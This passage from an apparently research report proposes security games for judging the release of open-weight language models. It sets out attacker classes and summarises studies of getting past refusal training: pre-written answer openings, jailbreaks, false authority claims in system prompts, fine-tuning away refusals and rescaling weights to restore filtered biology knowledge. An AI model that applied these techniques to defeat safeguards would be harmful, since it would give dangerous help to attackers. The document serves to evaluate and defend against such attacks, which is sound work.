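Here p is the probability of a valid result without an attack. If a model fails 5% of the time without an attack and an adversary makes it fail 65% of the time, the advantage is 0.60. The definition requires p to hold for every efficient way of choosing prompts without access to the model. Read literally, that includes copying a jailbreak from a website. A jailbreak that works on everything would lower p and so raise the baseline failure rate, and an adversary who used it would have no advantage. An evaluator who wants known jailbreaks to count has to measure p on ordinary use instead.

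Villa and colleagues place open models such as Llama and DeepSeek under `see_model`, a flag that lets the adversary see the finished weights but not alter them before the winning test. The adversary receives the model and returns only a context and a prompt. The challenger then runs INFER on its own unaltered copy. The adversary can fine-tune a private copy while looking for a good prompt, but that copy's outputs don't count. Someone who downloads a model, trains away its refusals and gets every answer they wanted therefore does not win the game unless the same prompt also works on the original.

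An evaluator could try to fix this with `inject_learn` by treating the attacker's fine-tuning as the last round of training. The adversary would read the model before that round and choose that round's data, and the winning test would use the altered model. This describes a customer of a company's fine-tuning service quite well. The challenger still runs the training with its own settings, so the adversary cannot pick the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), start again after a failed attempt or edit the weights directly.

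The rule against trivial wins could also exclude the most important attack on open weights. Training a model to answer harmful questions and then asking it some has the same structure as the elephant example, so a strict ψ would rule it out. A suitable ψ would have to distinguish an attacker who gets back only the text they trained on from one who trains away refusals and learns something new. The general definition leaves the choice of ψ to whoever applies it.

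### Conditions for surviving retraining

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and trains them on harmful examples. They list four conditions that a defended model should meet, and call a model that meets them "immunized". They do not write a game with a challenger and a hidden bit.

In the paper's notation, M*[t] is the defended model after the attacker has trained it for t steps, and f measures how harmful its output is. Here φ is a number, the highest acceptable value of f, and is unrelated to the predicate above.

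The main condition is resistance. A model has strong resistance if f(M*[t]) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains. It has weak resistance if the attacker needs at least a certain number of training steps to push f above φ. The defender tries to make that number larger than the attacker can carry out.

A model too damaged to do anything would also meet the resistance condition, so the defended model must perform about as well as the original on ordinary tasks, a condition called stability. Generalization requires the defence to work against harmful examples that the defender did not use to build it, since the attacker will use their own. For example, a defence built on toxic comments may face an attack that uses other toxic comments or, in the harder version, examples from a different domain, such as criminal how-to questions.

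The last condition, trainability, is that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as before. The paper makes this optional because a model without it is still protected. It includes the condition because, if a defence blocks all fine-tuning, plenty of people with no bad intentions will work on removing it.

Of the four definitions, this one fits open release best, because the attacker's changes to the weights count towards success. But it covers only part of what someone who downloads the model can do. The formal attack is supervised fine-tuning, or training on prompts paired with the desired answers. The paper leaves out reinforcement learning, direct editing of the weights, and attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch.

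Weak resistance also measures the attacker's effort only in training steps, which leaves out the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that all the earlier defences they tested failed once they varied the attacker's learning rate. Weak resistance has no baseline either, so a model fails if its harmfulness ends up above φ, even if the attacker could have got the same help from a model that was already available.

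### Harm has no hidden bit

A sceptic could say that these games resemble cryptographic ones but lack the clear winning condition that makes those work, so they remain vague however precisely their other rules are stated. In an encryption game, a hidden bit settles who won. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked, what they already knew and what they do next, and reasonable people disagree about it.

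The objection does not apply to the privacy and unlearning games, because the attacker wins by guessing a hidden bit that has a definite value. But these games measure only whether a model leaks data, not whether it gives dangerous help.

Villa and colleagues accept the objection. They state that φ cannot be implemented, and treat it as something each application must supply. This is enough to prove theorems. For instance, they show that when a system that generates answers is combined with a separate system that vets them, the combination inherits its security from the two parts. But φ cannot be used in an experiment, because nobody can compute it.

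One reason to expect φ to stay out of reach is that a computable test for harm would itself be a filter, as Villa and colleagues note in discussing work by Ball and colleagues on the limits of filtering. A company that hosts a model could run every answer through the test, which would solve much of the problem. With open weights, where filters are optional, the test would mainly help evaluators.

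In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, the defender defines harm by choosing both the measure f and the threshold φ. The paper recommends using measures that other researchers have validated for the specific kind of harm, and setting the threshold to the guarded model's harmfulness before any attack. Defining harm this way makes the conditions testable, but it also lets the party that wants to publish the model define failure, so a developer who chooses a lenient f will pass.

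The objection is right that no game of this kind can show a model to be harmless, but it is weaker when a game is used only to test for a specific capability. A game needs a condition that both sides can check afterwards, and some dangerous tasks have one. For example, a program can check whether an exploit gives control of the target machine. Such a check establishes a capability, but people still have to argue about how much harm would follow from it. For tasks like planning an attack with a pathogen, where nobody can safely test the answer, evaluators rely on a judge instead.

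### When a judge stands in for the predicate

The judge is usually another language model, because human review is slow and expensive. It takes the request and the response as input and labels the attack as successful or not. It tends to detect text that sounds harmful.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that shows how poorly f can measure danger. They computed f with a classifier trained to spot harmful answers. As a control, they took a model with random weights, and so no prior knowledge, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. It learned to mimic these examples and scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness, depending on the learning rate. Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored lower, between 0.72 and 0.74, after the same attack.

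*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labellers. The researchers ran five common attacks on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average these did little better than guessing. Because the set contained only flagged responses, it lacked the plain refusals that any judge classifies correctly. Judges would do better on everything a model writes, but an attacker's successes come from the flagged responses, where these judges did poorly.

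An attack that makes many attempts can turn a judge's rare mistakes into a high score. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions of a request and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts on a model that always refuses will still produce about ten "successes". In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N looked like the strongest attack but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that attackers can also deliberately inflate judges' scores, and that a judge's robustness depends heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions.

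Adding more judges does not solve this. On some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. An evaluator also cannot assume that a judge's errors will cancel when comparing two models. In the unlearning game, the attack's bias cancels because the same examples appear on both sides, but a judge's error depends on the model being judged. On requests with no attack added, one judge was right 45% of the time about a Llama model's responses and 58% of the time about a Gemma model's.

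Human judges are better, but they also replace the predicate with something easier. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored whether the model had gone along with the request. They counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, and instructions even if they would fail in practice, so an attacker could win with useless output. The reverse error is also possible. A judge looking for compliance with a malicious request would have found nothing to flag in CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, which had no openly malicious wording.

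*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes having people label a sample of the flagged responses and multiplying the reported success rate by the share they confirm. If they confirm a quarter of the flags, an 80% success rate becomes 20%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed, because nobody labels those. The sample also has to come from the same model and attack as the reported rate, since the judge's error rate varies with both. An open-weight model therefore needs new labels for each fine-tuned version. The researchers leave the effect of tampering on judges to future work.

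## A security game for an open-weight release

The release game below describes a person who downloads a model, changes it and uses the changed version, which none of the earlier games quite does. Its parts come from published work on tamper resistance, model evaluation and cryptography, but none of those works combines them in this form.

The release game builds on *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), in which a defender releases a model with a safeguard, an attacker with limited computing power changes the weights, and a metric scores the changed model for safety. The paper considers only attackers who fine-tune, not those who write clever prompts. The release game includes both, treats tools as a separate capability, and can compare the new model with what attackers already have.

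### The rules

Before the game starts, the evaluators fix:

- the adversary class C, meaning the operations the attacker may use;
- the budget B, meaning the limits on the attacker's compute, data, money, skill and time;
- a pool of harmful tasks, such as breaking into a set of test machines;
- a judge, which marks each attempt at a task as a pass or a fail;
- a threshold τ, the share of passes at which the model's help becomes unacceptable.

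The game then has five steps:

1. The developer outputs the weights W, along with any code and documentation that belong to the release.
2. The adversary A works on the model, using only the operations in C and spending no more than B.
3. A returns a working system S, which takes a task and produces an attempt at it.
4. The challenger draws tasks from the pool that A has not seen, and runs S on each of them.
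5. The judge marks the attempts. A wins if the share of passes is at least τ.

S can be an altered model or, if the attacker may only send text, a program that rewrites each task into a prompt the model will answer. In the text-only case, A never receives W, and the challenger keeps the model and answers A's queries. The rules can also allow attackers to adjust their prompts by hand as they go, by making a person part of S with a fixed number of minutes per task.

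The challenger draws the tasks after A has handed over S, so A cannot prepare for those particular tasks. OpenAI did something similar when it tested gpt-oss before release. It trained the model on hacking puzzles of high-school and college difficulty, used a separate public set of puzzles to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

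### What counts as resistance

A released model W is resistant to class C with budget B if

Pr[A wins] ≤ ε for every adversary A in C that stays within B.

The probability covers everything that varies by chance: the attacker's training run, the model's sampling of words and the draw of tasks. If τ is 30% and ε is 5%, the claim is that nobody in the class, working within the budget, has more than a 5% chance of building a system that passes 30% of the tasks. The formula bounds the winning probability itself, without subtracting ½ as in the encryption game, because nobody can write a working exploit by guessing. Keeler and Smyth note that cryptographers do the same when the adversary has to achieve something specific.

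The requirement to hold against "every adversary" is the demanding part. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the definition of recovery time, the number of training updates an attacker needs to reduce the model's error on harmful examples to a chosen level. For a family of attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest one. The paper calls a guarantee about a single attack "attack-relative" and one that covers the whole family "robust". A laboratory that tests its model by fine-tuning it once, with one learning rate, has at best an attack-relative result.

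Evaluators can get closer to the robust kind by searching for the most harmful attack settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model with an attack and reported the most harmful outcome, which is still only a lower bound on the worst case.

The budget needs several separate limits. Suppose one attack takes 1,000 hours on a graphics processor and 50 training examples, while another takes 10 hours and 20,000 expert-written examples. Which is cheaper depends on what hardware and experts cost. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring attacks in cryptography, lists the attacker's resources in a ledger, keeps the prices separate, and reports cases in which different cost assumptions reverse a ranking. In the release game, B is such a ledger, and an attacker has to stay within every limit in it. Some limits could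 come from Zhang's six attributes, such as prior knowledge of the domain.

### Four classes and one extra power

The classes differ only in the operations they permit:

| Class | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Send text through the model's normal interface and read the replies |
| Inference control | Everything a prompting attacker may do; run the unmodified weights and control everything about how they generate output |
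| Fine-tuning | Everything an inference-control attacker may do; continue training the weights, with any data, objective and settings |
| Weight editing | Everything an inference-control attacker may do; change the weights directly, without ordinary training |

An inference-control attacker can, for example, write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. They can also alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Hossain and colleagues count such alterations as tampering, along with changes to the weights, but this report counts them as inference control because they leave the weight files unchanged. A weight-editing attacker might delete some weights or merge the model with another.

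An attacker can leave a power unused, so the inference-control class includes every prompting attacker, and the fine-tuning and weight-editing classes each include every inference-control attacker. A model that resists fine-tuning attackers therefore also resists prompting attackers with the same budget. However, a model that resists fine-tuning attackers who have an afternoon may not resist a prompting attacker who has a year.

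It also holds only if the testers of the larger class had all the powers of the smaller one. The attackers in Tamirisa and colleagues' setting fine-tune but do not craft jailbreaks, so a good result against them does not show that the model withstands prompting. Similarly, customers of a company's fine-tuning service can retrain the model but have little control over how it generates output, so their class neither contains the inference-control class nor falls inside it.

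Neither fine-tuning nor weight editing includes the other as an attacker capability. An attacker who can set every weight to any value could in principle reproduce the result of any fine-tuning run, but without training would have no practical way to find the right values. An attacker who can only fine-tune can adjust the existing weights but cannot remove a layer or splice in part of another model.

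Real attackers who download a model can do both, and the combination can be stronger than either. Rosati and colleagues worked with two versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had trained one version on ordinary data and the other on data from which they had filtered hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues took the filtered version, multiplied one set of weights in its attention mechanism (which relates the words of a text to each other) by 8, and divided a matching set by 8. The two changes cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but it responds differently to training. They then trained the models on biology questions for 293 updates:

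| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rescaled weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance came from how its weights happened to be scaled. That conclusion seems too strong, since the filtered model still trailed on new questions and each figure averages only three runs. But a one-pass edit to some of the weights clearly helped the training attack, and an evaluator who allowed only training would have missed it. For a publicly downloadable model, the evaluator should let the attacker fine-tune and edit the weights in any order.

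Tool use is a separate power because any of these attackers may or may not have it. Each class has a version with tools, which contains the version without them. Wallace and colleagues tested fine-tuning with tools by training gpt-oss to use a web browser for biology tasks and a terminal for hacking.

Some attackers in different classes cannot be ranked by capability when they have different tools. Suppose a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Tse and colleagues point out that such a model can still use the missing information if a search tool supplies it. A prompting attacker with a search tool may therefore obtain facts that a fine-tuning attacker without one cannot. But the fine-tuning attacker can remove refusals that would stop the prompting attacker from getting any answer.

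### The model has to be useful

So that a developer cannot win by publishing random numbers, the release game borrows the stability condition from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The developer has to meet it before any resistance result counts:

U(W) ≥ (1 − δ)·U(W₀)

U is a score on ordinary tasks, W₀ is the developer's model without the safeguard, and δ is the drop in score the evaluators will tolerate. If δ is 5% and W₀ scores 80, the released model has to score at least 76.

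It is harder to say whether the attacker's system must also stay useful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes that it must. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, so a defence can succeed by ensuring that hostile training destroys that ability. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. When they relaxed this limit to 20%, the measured harmfulness rose. With no limit, some models sounded harmful but may have been too damaged to help anyone. They add that the limit may not be a general requirement for a successful attack, and that they imposed it partly to avoid rewarding attacks that only inflate the harmfulness score.

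The release game needs the limit on capability loss only if the judge checks nothing beyond whether the model complied, since a model can comply and produce nonsense. If the judge checks that an exploit works, a ruined model will fail the tasks without any extra rule. The limit could even do harm in that case, because it would disqualify an attack that made the model worse at history but better at hacking.

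### Comparing with an existing model

The game so far measures how much harm a model can help with, regardless of what attackers could do already. The marginal version compares the model with a reference system R, the best system the attacker could use if the developer did not release W. Write best(M) for the highest average score that any adversary in C, within B, can get out of a model M. Then:

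margin = best(W) − best(R)

The evaluators set a limit Δ on the margin, and the release passes for class C if the margin does not exceed Δ. The tasks, judge, class and budget are the same for both models, but the attack can differ because a prompt that works on one model may fail on the other.

Here is an invented example with 100 tasks, a limit of 10, and an existing open-weight model as the reference. The figures show how many tasks the best attacker in each class completes:

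| Class | New model | Existing model | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 12 | 10 | 2 | Pass |
| Inference control | 41 | 28 | 13 | Fail |
| Fine-tuning | 58 | 50 | 8 | Pass |

The release fails only against an attacker who controls inference. An evaluator who tested only prompting would have approved it, and so would one who tested only fine-tuning because the most powerful attacker seems to cover all the others.

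That theory is correct for absolute scores. An attacker's best score can't fall when the attacker gains a capability, so the scores in each model's column must rise or stay level. If a test shows a fall, the testers did not find the best attack for the larger class. With an absolute threshold, a model that passes against the fine-tuning class also passes against every class contained in that one.

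The margin is the new model's score minus the existing model's, and both scores rise with the attacker's capabilities, so the margin can grow or shrink. Moving from prompting to inference control adds 29 tasks to the new model's score and 18 to the existing model's, so the margin grows by 11. Moving on to fine-tuning adds 17 and 22, so it shrinks by 5. This could easily happen in practice. The new model might know more but stop refusing as soon as an attacker writes the start of its answer, while the existing model stops refusing only after fine-tuning, which then narrows the gap. The evaluator therefore has to compute the margin for every class of attacker that matters to the decision.

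The example treats the scores as exact. If the 100 tasks were a random sample and the two models' results were independent, the standard error of each margin would be between about 4 and 7 tasks. Nobody could then be sure that the true margin was above the limit when the measured one was 13, or below it when the measured one was 8. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the error, and using more tasks reduces it further.

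The example also assumes that attackers work alone. If someone publishes fine-tuned versions of both models, people who cannot fine-tune can download them. The figures for inference control then become at least 58 and 50, and the failure may disappear.

### Attacking both models equally hard

Evaluators often put more effort into attacking the new model than the old one. In the example, comparing the fine-tuned new model with the prompted old one gives a margin of 48 instead of 8. The reverse error is more dangerous because comparing the prompted new model with the fine-tuned old one gives −38, which makes the release appear to improve safety.

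Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them all the same tools. They acknowledged that this underestimated what the rivals could do at worst, which errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison. They partly made up for this by including Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. In outside biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model with browsing. Equal fine-tuning and tools could only have raised the rivals' scores, so the true margins were probably smaller. This makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little. If the margin had been large, they could not have told how much of it came from the model and how much from the extra training.

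Small margins can add up. Suppose each new model becomes the reference for the next, and five releases in a row have a margin of 8. Each passes a limit of 10, but attackers can now complete 40 more tasks than they could with the first reference model. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and recommend that developers periodically check whether it calls for a different threshold. An evaluator can compare each release with both the current reference and a fixed older model.

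### Wins that do not count

Some attackers would win against any release, however well protected, because an adversary with enough computing power could ignore W and train a dangerous model from scratch. The usual remedy is to cap the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the original model, and *Gradient Immunity* (2026) justifies a cap on the grounds that a richer attacker could build or adapt a separate harmful model. Such caps can still differ widely. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 training steps as an example of a reasonable limit, while Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing who still could not train such a model from scratch.

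The marginal version handles this case without a cap. An adversary that ignores W can also ignore R and get the same score. If ignoring W is the best attack on W, then best(R) is at least as high as best(W), and the margin is zero or less.

Cryptographers use similar reasoning when they study copy protection, which aims to stop someone who receives a program from turning it into two working copies. *Uncloneable Quantum Advice* (2023) describes an attack that no scheme can prevent, in which the adversary gives the complete program to one accomplice and nothing to another, who has to guess. The definition of security therefore counts only success beyond what this attack achieves.

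An attacker can also win by fine-tuning a model on the solutions to the same 100 tasks it will be tested on. The model can then simply repeat answers the attacker already had. Drawing new tasks in step 4 prevents this, provided they differ enough from anything the attacker could have collected. Wallace and colleagues dropped several puzzles from their validation set because those puzzles overlapped with their other sets.

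A harder case is an attacker who trains the model on a virology textbook, after which it can answer new virology questions. The rules should allow this, because real attackers can buy textbooks, and a capable model may learn far more from one than a weak model would. But part of the score is then due to the textbook. The marginal version of the game separates the model's contribution from the textbook's by giving the attacker on the reference system the same textbook.

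The attacker could also cheat by using tools, for example by building a system that passes each task to a stronger model over the internet and returns that model's answer. The evaluators can fix the list of permitted tools in advance. They can also replace the released model in the finished system with the reference model and run the tasks again. If the score barely changes, the released model was contributing little that the reference model could not.

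Instead of subtracting a baseline, one can write a rule against each trivial win, as Villa and colleagues do with their second predicate. In *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions*, Rogaway and Zhang warn that such rules can make a definition complicated or unconvincing, and propose a measure that discounts attacks to the extent that they are inevitable. The margin is similar, but its weakness is that it discounts everything the reference system can do, including things that nobody should have made possible.

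### Where the comparison with encryption fails

An open-weight release has no secret key. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines security games for a different kind of release, in which the developer publishes a transformed version of the weights and keeps the originals secret. In one of these games, the adversary wins by recovering the originals. Yang and colleagues attacked TaylorMLP, a scheme meant to let people run a model, but only slowly, and recovered more than 99.7% of the hidden weights to within 1% in every model they tested, for 22 cents or less per model. In an ordinary open-weight release, the adversary wins this game automatically because the developer has published the original weights.

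The lack of a key also creates a logical problem with "every adversary". *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) describes the problem for hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short string. There are more texts than short strings, so some pair of texts must share a string, and a short program that prints such a pair must exist. A hash function is secure if nobody knows how to write such a program. But the program is an efficient adversary, so the statement "no efficient adversary can find a pair" is false even for a secure hash function.

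The definition of resistance has the same flaw. For any release, there exists a program that stores the weights of a dangerous model and prints them. Evaluators can count all the work that went into the program against the attacker's budget, starting from what was public on the release date. This removes the realistic cases, but a program that contains the right numbers by luck still exists as a mathematical object. "Every adversary" therefore has to mean every adversary that somebody could build within the budget. What somebody could build depends on what people know, so a model can stop being resistant when someone publishes a better attack, even though its weights have not changed.

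Rogaway's own solution is to state each theorem as an explicit reduction, which turns any attack that somebody can carry out on a larger system into two actual texts that hash to the same string. A reduction has to rely on a hard problem, and Yang and colleagues want designers of weight-release schemes to name the problem their schemes rely on.

For safeguards inside ordinary weights, one candidate basis for a security guarantee is the difficulty of relearning information that the developer has removed. Rosati and colleagues show that removal alone does not ensure this difficulty. They construct a model whose last layer gives the same output for every question, so the output contains no information about the correct answers. The earlier layers still compute everything needed to find those answers, and in one version of the construction a single training step restores them. Any guarantee would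 also need to limit how quickly training can change the model, which information content does not determine.

Yang and colleagues observe that the security parameter in a weight-release scheme is usually fixed, for example by the size of the model. A resistance result therefore has to include specific numbers for the budget, the threshold and the probability.

These failures rule out proofs, at least for now, but Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, argues that definitions would matter even without proofs, because a precise goal helps people find attacks and tell whether they are discussing the same thing. He also prefers simple definitions that give the adversary generous powers over complicated ones that try to describe real attackers faithfully. For a release, that is a reason to let one attacker combine fine-tuning, editing and tools, even if few real attackers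 would use all three.

A developer could then report, for example, that attackers with all of those powers, $100,000 and three months completed at most 24 of 100 tasks with the new model and 19 with the reference model. If a rival team completes 40 with the new model, under the same limits and on tasks from the same pool, it shows that the developer's attackers were too weak. The number of tasks the rival team can complete with the reference model would determine whether the five-task margin was also wrong.

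## Attackers who use the model without changing it

Prompting attackers and inference-control attackers both use the weights as the developer published them, but they differ in how much control they have over how the model is run. If a tester writes only "we tested the model through its API", readers can't tell which kind of attacker the test imitated. Either kind may also have tools.

### Sending text

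A prompting attacker controls only the user's side of the conversation. Someone else sets the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the rules for picking words, the length limit and any filters.

An attacker who can only prompt the model still has many options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put 16 worked questions and answers before the question the model had to answer. This is still prompting because it is all text, and the same is true of a long conversation or a prompt that includes a whole book. An attacker may also use a second AI model to write and refine thousands of prompts. The computing used by the second model counts toward the attacker's budget but doesn't change the attacker's access to the first model.

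A prompt found by computing on the weights is harder to classify. Some attacks use a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes it comply, and the result is ordinary text. Whoever runs the search needs the weights and so is not a prompting attacker, but someone who only copies the finished string from a website counts as one. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who uses a public model's weights to find prompts that will work on another company's private product built from that model.

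### Running the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | prompt, answer so far)

Software outside the weights samples a token using the model's probabilities for the next token, adds it to the answer, and repeats. An inference-control attacker runs this software, so they can write the system prompt and part of the answer, choose the sampling rule, and repeat the process as often as their hardware allows.

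Control over the start of the answer is especially useful to an attacker. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that refusal training often works by making a refusal likely immediately after a harmful request. If the answer already begins cooperatively, the model is less likely to refuse.

Some companies give their customers part of this control. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, attacked DeepSeek's V4-Pro using only DeepSeek's official API (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack:

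| Kind of attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplied start of the answer | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

DeepSeek's API falls between the two classes. Its customers can write the system prompt and the start of the model's answer, but they cannot access the model's internal activations, and DeepSeek can revoke their access. A tester should therefore list the controls that an interface grants. A jailbreak written for the previous model, V3.2, worked on V4-Pro every time through the user's message alone, so the attack did not need the extra controls.

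Some attacks are hard to classify as either inference control or tampering with the weights. In one, O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to find small disturbances that produced correct answers, then added them to their models' internal activity at five layers. This resembles training, but the weight files stay the same, so it counts as inference control. The attack was effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances had mostly improved the model's guessing.

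An adapter, a small file of extra trained weights loaded alongside the original, counts as fine-tuning even though it leaves the original files unchanged, because merging the two files gives an ordinary retrained model. In their study of prefill attacks, Struppek and colleagues ran some of the largest models with each weight rounded to four bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding changes the weights, but it is reasonable to treat it as inference control if its only purpose is to fit the model onto the machine, whereas someone who chooses a rounding because it weakens refusals is editing the weights.

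These lines are partly conventions. They matter for labelling a result, but a person who has downloaded the model can cross them freely.

### What a download changes

Every limit on an attacker who can only prompt a model comes from software on someone else's machine. People who download the weights run the model with their own software, so after the release, any prompting attacker with a machine that can run the model has inference control. A refusal rate measured through a chat window then applies only to attackers without that hardware.

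Many people may be unable to run the largest models on their own computers. Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. At four bits each, the weights alone would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But an attacker can rent machines, or use a hosting company that passes the controls on to its customers, as DeepSeek does. Smaller models need much less memory, so an attacker with a modest computer can get the same control over a less capable model. Struppek and colleagues found that small and large models from the same family were, with one exception, about equally vulnerable when the attacker supplied the start of the answer.

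Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026 through its apps and API, and promised the weights by November 4. A refusal rate measured in the chat app at launch would have applied to everyone outside the company for less than two weeks. It would still apply to people who kept using the app, but the risk that matters for a release decision comes from people who download the weights.

### The test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

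*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published by FAR.AI on November 9, reports a test in which researchers asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they simply made the request, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they also wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every domain they tested.

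Out of 1,000 requests, the number of harmful answers rose from about three with direct requests to as many as 994. The second figure is a maximum, not an average across all the domains. Even so, a developer could learn almost nothing from the direct-request figure about what someone running the weights could get the model to answer.

Because the text never changed, the attack takes hardly any skill to repeat. Once one person finds an opening that works, anyone who controls the start of the model's answer can paste it in.

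Inference control may not explain the whole jump, because the two conditions differ in effort as well as access. A direct request is the weakest attack a prompting attacker can make. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also refused direct requests, but it complied when given a jailbreak that used only the user's message. The 0.3% is therefore a lower bound on what prompting attackers can get from K3.1 Pro, and a good jailbreak might get much more. To measure how much the extra control adds, testers would have to compare the supplied opening with the best jailbreak someone could find in the same amount of time.

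It is also unclear how useful the answers were. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers confirmed only about 22% of the responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. If the same were true here, the maximum would fall from 99.4% to about 22%, which is still some 70 times the rate for direct requests. Struppek and colleagues report that the attacks barely reduced the ability of DeepSeek's model in biology, chemistry and coding. K3.1 Pro has abilities that attackers could misuse, since AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) ranks it level with a leading closed model from June on simulated network attacks.

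All 50 models in the prefill study, which came from six developers, were vulnerable, so K3.1 Pro is not unusual. The study used 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated it as strongly helpful. Some models that reason at length before answering resisted general-purpose openings better, but openings tailored to the particular model still worked on them.

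The study's control condition is worth copying. The attackers had 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each, or 115 tries per request, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no opening. This let them separate how much of the attack's success came from the openings and how much came from repeated tries.

### Tools and outside information

An attacker gives a model a tool by connecting it to outside software, such as a search engine or a terminal. The model's output triggers an action, and the result returns to the model as text. Retrieval is tool use that returns documents, and a scaffold is the software that runs this cycle of output, action and result.

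A person can do some of the work of tools and scaffolds by hand. Someone who pastes a scientific article into a chat window has only sent text, so they are a prompting attacker without tools. Someone who copies commands from the chat into a terminal, and copies the errors back, is doing what a scaffold does, but more slowly. Evaluators can allow this without granting tool access, as long as they count the time the person spends.

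O'Brien and colleagues show why outside information matters. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, hoping that a model that had never learned the material could not pass it on. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject on ordinary tests than an unfiltered model did, and they also resisted long fine-tuning.

The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on the open-book version, so although filtering had removed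 the facts, the filtered models could still understand and use them when given the abstract.

A second defence, circuit breaking, is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Models with this training resisted answering even when given the abstract, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A developer may therefore be right that a model "lacks dangerous biological knowledge" but still misjudge what an attacker could do with it. The closed-book score applies to someone with no documents and no search engine, which describes hardly anyone who can download a model. Developers who base a claim on a test without tools should say so, because such a test cannot support a statement about what people will do with the release.

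O'Brien and colleagues fairly object that if a search tool can find the material, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for their test, in which the abstract made each question trivial for a non-expert. In the terms of the release game, the model's margin over a person with the abstract would be close to zero. The objection is less clearly right for an attacker who has to combine dozens of papers, understand the methods and notice which steps are missing. A capable model might save that person months, and multiple-choice questions put to a small model cannot show whether it would. The filtered models were also weaker than other open models of their size, so they are poor evidence of what a frontier model could do with a library of papers.

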